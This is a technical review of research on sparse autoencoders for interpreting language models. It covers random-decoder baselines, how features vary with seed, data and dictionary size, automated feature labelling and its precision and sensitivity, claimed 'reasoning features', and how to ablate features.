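This raises doubts about the tests more directly than about SAEs. A frozen decoder has learned no directions, so if it scores about as well as a trained one, a high score is not evidence that a dictionary has the right directions. The similar scores aren't evidence that the trained dictionary has the wrong directions either, because a perfect dictionary might score the same. Korznikov and colleagues also present their results as a criticism of how people evaluate SAEs rather than a verdict on the method. They attribute the high probing scores partly to size, since among tens of thousands of features some will match a given concept by chance.

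No single baseline produced all of the near-ties, so they are less complete than they appear from the headline numbers. The table shows the scores of the BatchTopK SAEs with 160 active features.

| Version | Explained variance | Probing, one feature | Probing, five features | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
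| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The frozen decoder nearly matches the trained SAE on probing but does much worse on editing, and the soft-frozen decoder does the reverse. Each test included 30 comparisons across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama 3 8B, with three training runs per version. The trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons for explained variance, 21 for probing with one feature and 20 for editing.

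The soft-frozen decoder is also only partly random. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting value can have a similarity of 0.6 to another direction. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so training can still give every feature a large learned component. Raising the minimum similarity from 0.8 to 0.95 reduces the possible learned component to about 0.31. With the higher minimum, explained variance fell from 0.79 to 0.69, editing from 0.73 to 0.68 and probing from 0.66 to 0.64.

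Another weakness of causal editing is that near-tied scores around 0.5 provide almost no information about either dictionary. An edit that changes nothing should score about 0.5, because it fails to move Paris to Japan but leaves everything else alone. On Llama 3 8B, one JumpReLU SAE with a frozen decoder scored 0.49 despite an explained variance of 0.000, while the fully trained version scored 0.53.

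The frozen versions of the TopK SAE were also competitive, even though TopK had done so well on synthetic data. These scores don't establish Korznikov and colleagues' conclusion that its success there was an artefact of the simple setup. If the tests cannot detect whether a dictionary has the right directions, they cannot show that TopK SAEs have the wrong ones on Gemma.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, randomised the language model instead. They trained TopK SAEs on Pythia open models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. In many settings, descriptions of the features predicted their activity about as well for the random copies as for the trained models. The gap was wider in the smallest models, which fits the clear difference that Bricken and colleagues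 had found in a one-layer transformer. As a control, the group replaced each token's starting vector with new noise every time the token appeared, and the scores dropped to about chance.

A random transformer still receives real text, which may explain most of this. If an activation is a sparse sum x = Dz, multiplying it by any matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z, which changes the directions but not the sparse code z. Random layers can therefore pass on sparse structure already in the text. In toy models, Heap and colleagues also found signs that random networks make their inputs sparser, and they leave open which effect matters more.

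They then measured how many different tokens each feature responded to. In the random models, features tended to fire on one or a few tokens at every depth, while in the trained models they became less tied to particular tokens in later layers. A single-word feature may describe a random network well, but it reflects nothing the network has learned. Researchers cannot distinguish these cases using description scores, so the group recommends random models as a routine baseline. They do not claim that SAEs fail to find learned features in trained models.

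### Training again from a different start

Every SAE starts from random weights, and its directions may not move far from them at first. In one Gemma run by Korznikov and colleagues, explained variance had reached 0.80 after 5% of training, compared with 0.86 at the end, while most decoder directions had hardly changed. If small adjustments to random directions can produce a good reconstruction, different starting weights could easily lead to different features.

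Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that changing only the random seed can change which features a sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns. They trained two TopK SAEs with 32,768 features on the sixth MLP of Pythia 160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. They then paired the features one to one to maximize their average cosine similarity, once for the encoder directions and once for the decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner and both similarities were at least 0.7. The two SAEs shared 42% of their features, compared with only 30% for SAEs with 131,072 features on an MLP of Llama 3 8B.

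With nine seeds, about 35% of a typical dictionary's features still appeared in no other run. That share fell slowly as the group added seeds, and the best-fitting curve levelled off above zero.

Shared features had better descriptions on average, but some unshared features also scored well. One, for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, had a description score of 0.87 but a similarity of only 0.10 to its partner in the other run. Someone who trains a single SAE will therefore miss some features that are easy to interpret.

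Training for longer increased the overlap between runs, while adding features to the dictionary or making more of them active at once reduced it. SAEs with an L1 penalty agreed more than TopK SAEs at the same sparsity, but higher agreement does not imply higher accuracy. TopK recovered far more true features than three other designs on synthetic data, and L1 SAEs did badly on the formal languages. Two runs can also make the same mistake, because absorption lowers the loss in both, so a repeated feature may be wrong even though it does not depend on the random start.

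A shared seed can also make dictionaries look more alike than they would if trained from different seeds. Paulo and Belrose learned from the Gemma Scope team that every SAE in that collection started from the same seed. They suspect that this contributed to the feature matches another group reported between SAEs on neighbouring layers.

Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences between runs to the loss having many local minima. *Feature Recovery Requires Structured Event Regimes in Sparse Reconstruction* argues that the sparse-reconstruction objective itself can encourage features to merge and split, and that choosing some features first changes what is left for later ones to explain. Different early choices can then lead to different dictionaries, even with unlimited data.

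Some runs that seem to disagree may also be describing the same thing in different ways. If activations fill a plane evenly, any pair of perpendicular axes describes it equally well, so two runs can learn different axes for the same plane. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* cites a 2026 study by Gerasimov and colleagues that found this kind of pattern. Features that changed with the seed contributed little to reconstruction or prediction, and they clustered in low-dimensional subspaces that reappeared across runs. Concepts that lie along curves are one possible cause.

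### Training on less data

*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, a study from October 2026, compares SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million activations with reference SAEs trained on 500 million. On Gemma 2 2B, reconstruction was close to the reference at 5 million. Probing accuracy barely depended on the amount of data, and interpretability scores were sometimes higher with less data. The features needed much more data to stabilize. The table shows the share of features that matched the reference under the same strict rule Paulo and Belrose used.

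| Activations used for training | BatchTopK SAE | ReLU SAE |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 16.9% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 28.9% | 47.3% |

Checking only whether the encoder and decoder pairings agree would hide how much paired features can differ. At 5 million activations, the two pairings gave the same partner for 67% of the BatchTopK features, but the average similarity between paired decoder directions was only 0.45. Features with that level of similarity can respond to quite different things. In one ReLU SAE, for example, a feature for medical words, particularly about cancer, was paired with one that responded to mathematical expressions and code.

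Even the strict figures may be too high. In two of the three matched pairs the study prints as examples, the feature has the same position in both dictionaries. With thousands of positions, that would be very unlikely unless both runs started from the same random weights. Part of the agreement may therefore come from shared starting weights rather than from the data.

The study also proves that an SAE trained on part of the data and one trained on all of it converge to the same features as both amounts of data grow. The proof assumes that all the best dictionaries contain the same features and that training finds one of these dictionaries. Repeated training runs give reason to doubt both assumptions.

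### Larger dictionaries and feature splitting

Changing the size of the dictionary also changes its features. In feature splitting, a broad feature in a small dictionary becomes several narrower ones in a larger dictionary. If features kept splitting without limit as dictionaries grew, there would be no natural dictionary size and no final list of concepts.

Leask (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, used two methods to test whether SAEs find a complete list of basic features. The first moves features from a larger SAE into a smaller one. Some could replace existing features that behaved similarly, while others improved the smaller SAE's performance, so it had been missing information. The second trains a further SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of the larger one, as if each direction were an activation. Many of the larger SAE's features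 were combinations of features from a smaller SAE. These results suggest that small SAEs are incomplete and that the features of large ones are not basic units. Leask recommends choosing the size that suits the task or looking for a different method.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that a fixed set of basic features could still produce all this variation. They call these features atoms and assume that every activation is a sparse sum of them. They also assume that every atom often occurs without any given other atom. Under these and some technical conditions, they prove that a dictionary with m features recovers every atom whose frequency p satisfies

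p ≥ C × T(m)

where T(m) is the combined frequency of all atoms after the m most common ones and C is a constant. They call this the recovery principle. As m grows, T(m) shrinks, so the dictionary gains rarer atoms and keeps the common ones it already had.

If the frequency of the atom at rank i is proportional to 1/i², a dictionary with m features is guaranteed to recover only about √m atoms, up to a constant factor. For a dictionary of 4,096 features, √m is 64. In the group's simulations, SAEs recovered a much larger share of the atoms.

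The principle's predictions go against the usual view of SAEs. Many features of a small dictionary should reappear in every larger one, and dictionaries trained on different texts should share their common features. An extension of the theorem to hierarchies of concepts predicts that broad features lost to splitting will return once the dictionary is large enough. Peng and colleagues tested this with TopK SAEs of nine sizes, from 512 to 131,072 features, on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector.

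About 70% of the decoder directions in the dictionaries of 4,096 features had a match in all five larger ones, again with a minimum similarity of 0.7. Between dictionaries of 16,384 features trained on different collections of text, 26 to 59% of the directions matched. For comparison, the group used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the perpendicular directions along which data vary most. Usually about 1% of the PCA directions matched, and at most 15%. These lower rates make it less likely that the SAE directions matched only because the training texts were alike. But PCA is a weak baseline, because its directions must all be perpendicular and a small change in the data can turn many of them.

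The group also found broad features that disappeared and came back. For three of the dictionaries, the table shows how often the feature for words starting with "a" fired on words with four different beginnings.

| Features in the dictionary | ab- | ah- | ap- | as- |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 96% | 100% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 24% | 100% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 95% | 100% | 93% | 98% |

In the dictionary of 2,048 features, separate features had taken over words starting with "ab", "ap" and "as". Peng and colleagues decomposed these features' directions using the features of the largest dictionary as stand-ins for atoms. The direction for "ab" was roughly 0.85 times the pure "ab" direction plus 0.36 times the direction for "a". This is the same absorbed code, and it may also explain why Leask could decompose the features of a large SAE, if that SAE was still in the middle range, but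 nobody has tested this on the SAEs in question. The decomposition also depends on the largest dictionary having the right features.

The experiment changed the number of active features per text along with dictionary size, from 32 in the small dictionaries to 128 in the two largest. When the group gave the small dictionaries 128 as well, the dip disappeared, so the splitting may have come mainly from allowing too few active features. This fits the theory, which requires the right number of active features, but it makes the return of the "a" feature weak evidence for an effect of size. But with 128 active features, the share of the 4,096 directions that reappeared in all larger dictionaries fell from 73% to 59% on one model and from 69% to 64% on the other.

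### Stable features and frequent features

Paulo and Belrose conclude that SAEs diverge as they grow, and Peng and colleagues conclude that larger SAEs recover more and more stable features, but their measurements differ less than their conclusions do. Peng and colleagues also repeated some training runs with a different seed. The share of matching directions fell from 92% in dictionaries of 512 features to 87% at 4,096 and 54% at 32,768, while the number of matching directions rose from 470 to 3,564 and then to 17,856. A larger dictionary therefore contains more features that another run would find, along with many more that it would miss. The 54% is not far from the 42% that Paulo and Belrose found in dictionaries of the same size, using a stricter rule and another kind of model.

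It is uncertain whether these results carry over to ordinary language models. An embedding model summarises a whole text in one vector, while a language model's residual stream holds a vector for every token and must also carry information that later layers need. Peng and colleagues call the residual stream the natural next place to test their predictions.

Both groups find that common features tend to be more stable, although Paulo and Belrose's evidence is mixed. Peng and colleagues compared features that reappeared in all larger dictionaries with those that did not. In dictionaries of 16,384 to 65,536 features, a randomly chosen feature from the first group was more frequent than one from the second 80 to 92% of the time. The link was weaker in the smallest dictionaries. In the Pythia SAEs, the features that fired most often appeared in all nine runs and the rarest appeared in only one.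 Between these extremes, however, many unshared features fired more often than shared ones, and frequency seemed to fall as the similarity between matched features rose.

The synthetic test with unequal frequencies, where the true features were known, supports the same order of recovery. The test with equal frequencies shows where the recovery principle can fail. The dictionary had room for every true feature, so T(m) was zero. Under the principle, the SAE should then recover all of them, provided that training brings the loss close to its lowest possible value. The true directions with the right code would have reconstructed every activation exactly, but three of the four designs reached an explained variance of only around 0.7. The theorem also requires that small sets of directions remain easy to tell apart, and 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions may not meet that condition well.

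*Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2026) connects recovery to frequency in another way. In controlled experiments, an SAE's neurons reliably learned features with a single meaning when the neurons fired about as often as the features occurred in the data. An SAE could therefore miss a rare feature because its neurons fire too often, even if the dictionary has room for it. The group's method changes how often neurons fire by adjusting their offsets during training.

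## Naming a feature from the text that activates it

A trained dictionary is a list of numbered directions without names. To find out what a feature represents, researchers collect passages that activate it and look for what the passages have in common. People can do this for a few hundred features, but a typical dictionary has tens of thousands, so language models write the labels and grade them.

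### How a label gets its score

Researchers run a large body of text through the model and record where each feature fires. They show a language model, called the explainer, some passages that activate a feature, with the activating tokens marked, and the explainer proposes a short description. Another model, the scorer, reads the description and predicts which of a set of new passages activate the feature. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) explains that in SAEBench, the score is the share of correct predictions.

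A label based only on the passages that activate a feature most strongly may not fit those that activate it weakly. For example, most of the tokens that barely activated the Arabic feature were not Arabic. Kim and colleagues therefore drew five passages from each of four bands of activation strength.

The choice also affects the score. Suppose a feature has the label "threats" and researchers check it against 100,000 passages. These counts are invented:

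| | Feature fires | Feature does not fire | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passage contains a threat | 190 | 810 | 1,000 |
| Passage contains no threat | 10 | 98,990 | 99,000 |
| Total | 200 | 99,800 | 100,000 |

Someone who reads only activating passages sees only the first column, where the label is right 95% of the time. But the feature misses 81% of the threats, and a typical score would not reflect this. Suppose the scorer applies the label perfectly to 50 passages that activate the feature and 50 random ones that do not. It gets about 95% of the first group right and over 99% of the second, since fewer than 1 in 100 non-activating passages contain a threat, for an overall score of about 97%.

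We can treat the label as a prediction of when the feature fires. Its recall, the share of firings it covers, is 95%. Its precision, the share of matching passages on which the feature fires, is 19%. An early scoring method depended mostly on recall, so labels that were too broad could score well. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) describes a feature that fired at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The label "stop" scored highly, although the feature did not fire on the word in general.

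*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) measured precision and recall for 300 labels that GPT-4 had written for neurons in GPT-2 XL. All the labels had scores of at least 0.8, where 1 is perfect. The researchers had another model list words and phrases that fit each label, put them into sentences, and checked whether the neuron fired. Average precision was 0.64 and average recall was 0.50. A neuron labeled "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and it fired in a sentence about the Declaration of Independence.

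The score used only ten passages per neuron, five with the strongest activations and five random ones. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000", but its label is "the years 2000 and 2001". If one passage in a thousand contains "2001", the chance that any of the five random passages exposes the error is about 0.5%.

### Passages that should activate a feature but do not

Low precision can mean that the label is too broad or that the feature misses instances of its own concept. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, isolated the second problem by not using labels. They gave a language model 15 passages that activated a feature and asked for ten similar ones. They define the feature's sensitivity as the share of the new passages that activate it.

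In a Gemma Scope dictionary with a million features, 1,347 of the tested features had label scores of at least 0.9. Of these, 82 fired on no more than half of the new passages, and 23 on no more than a fifth. To check that the new passages were suitable, people compared them with real activating passages without knowing where each came from. They rated 79% of the passages that had failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from the real examples, and gave the same rating to 83% of the real activating passages.

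Most of the features tested did well, but Tian and colleagues had excluded features that fired too rarely or stopped firing on a shortened passage. This removed 79% of features in the million-feature dictionaries. The remaining features had an average sensitivity of 0.85 to 0.87, compared with 0.92 to 0.94 in dictionaries of 65,000 features. Sensitivity also fell as dictionaries grew in seven other sets of SAEs, each with a different design. Absorption is one cause, but probably not the only one, because Matryoshka SAEs, which reduce absorption, showed the same decline.

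In a TopK SAE, a feature can also stop firing because others overtake it. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested this on GPT-2 by paraphrasing texts in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*. One feature ranked 128th on the original text, the last of the 128 active places, and dropped out when it ranked 155th on the paraphrase. Of the active features closest to the cutoff, 94% dropped out, compared with 0.6% of those farthest from it.

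The group trained dictionaries of three widths with 32, 64 or 128 active features. They classed features that fired on 0.5 to 5% of inputs as rare. The average sensitivity of these rare features fell from 0.65 with 32 active features to 0.50 with 128, while dictionary width had almost no effect on it. Reconstruction improved with more active features, so anyone choosing that number by reconstruction would pick the setting in which rare features were least reliable.

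Tian and colleagues had found the opposite, that sensitivity fell with width and rose with the number of active features. They averaged over features of all frequencies and mostly studied other SAE designs, which may explain some of the difference. The definition of "rare" may explain more. In a dictionary of 12,288 features with 32 active, the average feature fires on at most 0.26% of inputs, so only features that fire at least about twice as often as the average count as rare. With 128 active, the average can be as high as 1.04%, and ordinary features count as rare too. The decline may therefore come partly from comparing different features. The group also measured sensitivity on the average of a text's token activations, although the SAEs had learned to reconstruct the activations of single tokens.

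Rare-feature sensitivity on new texts rose from 0.47 to 0.56, with little effect on reconstruction, when training included an extra loss term that keeps active features ranked above their closest competitors after a paraphrase. The extra term did not help on Gemma 2 9B. Perfect sensitivity on paraphrased text would not always be desirable, because some features may track the wording itself.

### Labels that depend on the choice of text

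A label can also be wrong because the passages come from too narrow a range of text. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi et al., 2021) found that a single neuron in BERT, a language model from Google, could seem to represent one simple concept when researchers read the passages that activated it most in one collection of text, while other collections suggested different concepts. The same was true of linear combinations of neurons. The paper attributes the illusion partly to the geometry of BERT's activations and partly to common text collections, which cover only narrow slices of possible English sentences.

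*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a body of text in which every doctor is male and every man is a doctor. A neuron that fires on these people fits the labels "doctor" and "male" equally well, and reading more of the same text cannot settle which is right. If the neuron makes a translation model choose the masculine "el doctor", the label "doctor" implies that the model is biased, but the label "male" does not.

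Searches for "reasoning features" face the same difficulty. Researchers compare written-out reasoning with other text and select the features that fire more on the reasoning. But written-out reasoning also contains many words such as "wait" and "let". Ma, Liang and colleagues tested such features in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (ICML, 2026), using 22 combinations of model, layer and reasoning dataset. For each combination, they took the 100 features that best separated the reasoning passages from web text.

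They then inserted a few of the words that most activate each feature into ordinary web text. Depending on the configuration, 45% to 90% of the features became more active. These figures include small effects, and the group kept the strongest result from several ways of inserting the words, which makes chance findings more likely. In the 14 configurations for the three main models, 23% to 66% of features showed a large effect.

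The group examined 248 of the features that did not respond in those configurations. Gemini 3 Pro proposed what each one detected and then looked for counterexamples. It wrote text with the suspected pattern but no reasoning to see whether the feature would fire, and it paraphrased reasoning passages to see whether the feature would stop firing. It classed none of the 248 as a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to stock phrases such as "Let's break down" or "We are given".

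Text without reasoning that strongly activates a feature counts more directly against the label than paraphrases that switch the feature off. In the sensitivity tests, features with clear concepts also missed similar passages, so a determined search could probably find paraphrases that switch off many good features. Ma and colleagues limit their conclusion to single features selected by this kind of comparison. A model could still spread reasoning across many features or represent it nonlinearly.

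They also steered Gemma 3 12B with its top three candidates and describe the effects as minimal changes or degradations, but two of the three caused large drops. Accuracy on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 37.9% to 13.6%, 20.2% and 33.3%. On the AIME mathematics competition, it fell from 26.7% to 20.0% and 10.0% with two features and stayed the same with the third. These drops do not show that the features carry reasoning, because the added vector was twice as strong as the feature's highest observed value and may simply have damaged the output. The lowest GPQA accuracy, 13.6%, is below the 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions.

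### Why sparsity might favour cue words

Ma and colleagues use a simple model to explain why an SAE might keep a cue word and lose the reasoning that accompanies it. They write an activation as

h = av₁ + bg

where v₁ is the direction of a cue such as "wait", and g is a random vector spread evenly over many other directions, all perpendicular. It represents the ways in which one piece of reasoning differs from another, such as its phrasing and its division into steps. The average squared length of g is 1, so if it covers 100 directions, each entry is typically about 0.1 in size.

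The dictionary already contains every direction, so any loss comes from the L1 penalty. As with shrinkage, the penalty reduces each entry by λ/2 and sets anything smaller than that to zero. Let a and b be 1 and λ be 0.5. The cue's entry falls from 1 to 0.75, so the code keeps 56% of the cue's squared length. With a cutoff of 0.25, only about one in 100 of the other entries stays nonzero on average, and the code keeps about 0.2% of the squared length of g. This share shrinks exponentially as g is spread over more directions. With TopK, it also approaches zero if the number of active features stays fixed.

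This shows that a sparse code discards variation between pieces of reasoning, but it doesn't show that the code would miss something they all share. Because g averages to zero, the cue is the only thing the examples have in common in this model. If reasoning also had a component of its own that was always present, that component would lie along one direction, and the penalty would treat it like the cue. The group presents the model as motivation for the experiments, not as a full account of SAE training.

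### When people check the labels

In the reasoning study, the same language model proposed the descriptions and judged them. Kim and colleagues point out that automated labelling in general is circular in this way, and built DECODE to bring people back into the process. Three experts each spent about two hours using it to check feature labels for Gemma 2 9B, and a classifier extended their judgements to the rest of the 16,384 features. By this count, 45 to 51% of the features had labels that fit, while 43 to 46% fired on passages with no common pattern.

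These percentages are rough because most of the labels came from the classifier, which performed poorly. Against a reference set of 233 features, the experts' own labels scored between 0.60 and 0.65 on F1 averaged equally across categories, while the classifier's scored only 0.23 to 0.29. On the same set, a method that relied on automatic scores alone identified 10% of the features with no pattern and rated 58% of them as well explained. The experts' sessions, including the classifier's additions, identified 67 to 87% of them. One author had prepared the reference labels with help from a language model, so they are not an independent standard.

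Reading features side by side also revealed an arbitrary split that their separate labels had hidden. One feature fired on words that start with "sta", such as "station" and "static", but not on "state", which had its own feature.

### Better labels and the limits of activating text

Some features that seem to have no pattern may still have a clear effect on the output, and DECODE's categories do not cover this possibility. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) labels features by their effects. One of its methods calculates which tokens' logits a feature's direction would raise if it acted on the output directly. Another sets the feature to a high value on random text and records which logits change most. One feature fired on passages about competition in business and finance but made words about war more likely.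 Together, these two facts suggest a feature for phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

The group tested whether sentences that fit a label activated the feature more than neutral sentences did, and whether a judge model could use the label to pick out text from a model steered with the feature. Labels based on activating text usually did better than output-based labels on the first test and worse on the second. Combining the two approaches generally gave the best results on both tests. The first test is lenient, since a feature could pass it while failing to activate on most instances of its concept.

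Other methods use a different source for the label or a different way to check it. Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, insert a decoder direction into a language model and train the later layers to describe it in words, without any activating passages. The method also works on features it was not trained on and on separately trained dictionaries. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* replaces prose labels with short word patterns that a program can check with little compute, which makes precision easier to measure. Counterexamples can also improve a label, as in the reasoning study, where they led to narrower descriptions of what the features detect.

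Enough varied text, including passages that ought to activate the feature, can establish that the feature detects a concept, but not that the model uses the feature. Replacing the feature's decoder direction with a random one after training would not change which passages activate it or any label based on those passages. This helps explain why dictionaries with random decoder directions can get good label scores.

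Huang, Geiger and colleagues tested whether a model uses a neuron's information about a concept, separately from whether the neuron detects that concept. For a neuron with a label about years, they would give the model a prompt such as "The year after 2023 is", replace the neuron's value with its value from a prompt about another year, and check whether the answer changed to match. Even for neurons with high-scoring labels, they found no evidence that the model used the neurons' information about the labelled concept to produce its answer.

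## Deleting one feature

If deleting a feature changes the output more than a comparable deletion elsewhere does, the model was using what the researchers removed. The size of the change also depends on the researchers' choices, such as the value they replace the feature with and the dictionary they use to split the activation into features.

### From activation to altered output

At one layer, ablation takes six steps:

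1. Run the model up to that layer and record the activation x for each token.
2. Encode x to get the feature values f.
3. Set one value, fᵢ, to zero and keep the others.
4. Decode, which gives x̂ − fᵢdᵢ.
5. Add back the original reconstruction error, x − x̂.
6. Put the result in place of x, run the remaining layers, and compare the output with that of an unedited run.

In step 5 the reconstruction cancels out:

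(x̂ − fᵢdᵢ) + (x − x̂) = x − fᵢdᵢ

The edit therefore removes one feature's contribution and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged, including the part the SAE cannot rebuild. Without step 5, the model would receive x̂ − fᵢdᵢ, and the change in output would combine the loss of one feature with the loss of the error, which can be much larger. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), which traces how models make verbs agree with their subjects, found that removing the errors in the residual stream severely disrupted the model. A researcher can also leave the error out of both runs and compare x̂ − fᵢdᵢ with x̂, but this measures the feature's effect in a damaged model.

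Any large enough edit will change the output, so a deletion needs a control. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) deletes an equal number of random features for comparison. But most features are inactive on any given token, and deleting an inactive feature does nothing. A stricter control would delete other features that are active on the same tokens and about as strongly as the features being tested.

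### The value that replaces the feature

Zero-ablation sets the feature's value to zero. Mean-ablation sets it to the feature's average m over some reference texts, so x becomes x − (fᵢ − m)dᵢ. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains that this deletes the information that varies across the reference texts and keeps what is constant. Suppose a French feature has the value 10 on French tokens and 0 on all others. If 1% of the reference text is French, the mean is 0.1, and the two methods give nearly the same result. If all of it is French, the mean is 10, so mean-ablation changes nothing on French tokens and the feature appears to have no effect there.

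Zero is an arbitrary value for many parts of a network. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, compare replacement values on a single scale. They pair each prompt with one that has the opposite answer, such as a true statement with a false one. If a neuron has the value a on the prompt and a′ on its partner, with midpoint m, then replacing its value with v gives a dose of

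λ = 2(m − v) / (a′ − a)

The neuron's own value is at λ = 1, the partner's value is at −1, and the midpoint, which favours neither answer, is at 0. If a neuron has the value 6 on the true statement and 2 on the false one, zero is at λ = −2, so zeroing the neuron pushes it well past its value for the opposite answer. If a sparse feature has the values 6 and 0, zero is at λ = −1, exactly the partner's value. Zero is thus a more natural baseline for SAE features than for most neurons, since a feature is usually off. Zero may still be an unusual value on a particular token, such as for the triangle feature on the word "triangle".

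Neither zero nor the mean is always the less damaging replacement value. In image networks, *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) found that setting units to zero did significantly less damage than setting them to their means.

*Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Deng, Wan and colleagues, 2025) uses a broader deletion called directional ablation, which removes everything along the feature's direction, whichever feature put it there. In the plane with three concepts at 120 degrees, A and B at strength 1 give the activation (0.5, 0.87). Ordinary ablation of feature A leaves exactly B. Directional ablation leaves (0, 0.87), where B's reading is only 0.75 because part of B lay along A's direction. Directional ablation also works where absorption has switched a feature off. On "short", for example, projecting out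 the direction of the inactive "starts with S" feature removes the letter information.

### Features for a single word

A feature that stands for one word is the simplest to test, because anyone can check whether the word is there. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) analysed 3.9 million features from six models. The sparse autoencoders (SAEs) came from three families: Gemma Scope (grouped with an earlier set for GPT-2), Llama Scope, and a community collection of BatchTopK SAEs.

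For the deletion tests, they chose single-token features, whose decoder direction was much closer to one token's starting vector than to any other's. They ran 4,096 passages of web text through each model, deleted each feature wherever it was active, and measured the change in that token's logit. The controls were other features of the same SAE with similar activation strength. In 178 of 208 layer conditions, deleting single-token features lowered the logit significantly more than deleting the controls did, after correction for the number of tests.

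| Model and dictionary | Layers with a significant drop | Median change in logit | Layers that affect later readings | Features whose token kept its rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, Gemma Scope | 26 of 26 | −0.0024 | 25 of 26 | 71% |
| Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK | 24 of 25 | −0.0050 | 25 of 25 | 68% |
| Gemma 2 9B, Gemma Scope | 42 of 42 | −0.0055 | 41 of 42 | 62% |
| Gemma 3 1B, Gemma Scope | 9 of 26 | −0.0030 | 24 of 26 | 91% |
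| Gemma 3 1B, BatchTopK | 18 of 25 | −0.0270 | 24 of 25 | 68% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Llama Scope | 31 of 32 | −0.3744 | 10 of 32 | 98% |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B, Llama Scope | 28 of 32 | −0.0031 | 11 of 32 | 96% |

The last two columns use the logit lens, which treats an intermediate activation as if it were the final one and ranks the tokens it would predict. Cho and colleagues call a layer an anchor if deletions there significantly change the readings at some later layer. The final column gives the share of features that showed what they call recovery, meaning that the token's rank stayed within twice its earlier value. They conclude that Gemma Scope and BatchTopK features are causally anchored, while Llama Scope features are locally redundant.

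"Recovery" is a misleading name, because it is measured at the layer of the deletion, before any later layer has run. A high figure means that the rest of the activation already pointed to the token. Deleting the supposedly redundant features of Llama 3.1 8B had the largest median effect on the final logits, about 150 times that of deleting the Gemma Scope features on Gemma 2 2B. Logit scales differ between models, but a difference this large makes "redundant" a poor description of the features' effect on the output.

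Most of the effects on Gemma were tiny. They were significant partly because the controls had almost no effect, with median changes of about 0.001 or less. Also, the logit measures how strongly the model favors the word as the next token at positions where the word's feature is already active, typically on the word itself. A drop means the model became less likely to write the word there, which doesn't necessarily mean it understood the word less well.

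Some of the drop follows from how Cho and colleagues chose the features. Gemma uses the same vectors to embed tokens and to compute their output logits, so subtracting a direction close to a token's vector late in the network lowers that token's logit almost automatically. To check this, they compared single-token features with the other features closest to the token's vector. The single-token features had significantly larger effects in eight of nine tests. In layer 1 of Llama 3.1 8B, however, the average drop was 1.91 for the single-token features and 1.32 for the comparison features, even though the comparison features were much less aligned with the token.

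The effect of deleting a feature also depended on the layer. On Gemma 2 2B with BatchTopK dictionaries, the average drop rose from 0.006 in the first quarter of the layers to 0.182 in the last quarter, while early deletions disrupted more of the intermediate readings. On Llama 3.1 8B, the pattern for the logit was reversed, with a drop of 1.83 at layer 1 and 0.11 at layer 30.

### One word in two dictionaries

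Cho and colleagues never tested Llama Scope on a Gemma model, so the difference between its results and those of the other families could come from the dictionary, the model, or both. They did test Gemma Scope and BatchTopK dictionaries on the same two models, and the results still differed. On Gemma 3 1B, the token kept its rank for 91% of Gemma Scope features and 68% of BatchTopK features.

This can happen because ablation removes fᵢdᵢ, and the dictionary determines both the value and the direction. Suppose two dictionaries are applied to the same activation in the same model. The activation contains a word's direction at strength 3, and the model's prediction changes only if the strength falls below 1.5. One dictionary represents the word with a single feature that contributes all 3. The other divides it among a feature for the word, one for its part of speech and one for its usual phrase,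 each of which contributes 1 along the word's direction. Deleting the first dictionary's feature changes the prediction, but deleting any one of the second dictionary's features leaves a strength of 2, so the prediction stays the same.

If an SAE can use fewer features at once, each has to account for more of the activation. Cho and colleagues varied the number of active features in TopK SAEs on layer 1 of Gemma 2 2B. Deleting one feature lowered the logit by an average of 0.152 with 25 active features, 0.094 with 50, 0.060 with 75 and 0.036 with 100. For JumpReLU SAEs, the drop was about 0.04 at every setting.

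*Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found a similar difference in how widely dictionaries for video models spread information. A classifier recognised actions from the feature values. Removing the 50 most important features of a standard SAE lowered the classifier's accuracy from 19.1% to 16.3%. With an SAE whose training also compared different moments of the videos, removing just 10 features lowered it from 20.2% to 10.9%. These deletions affected the classifier rather than the video model.

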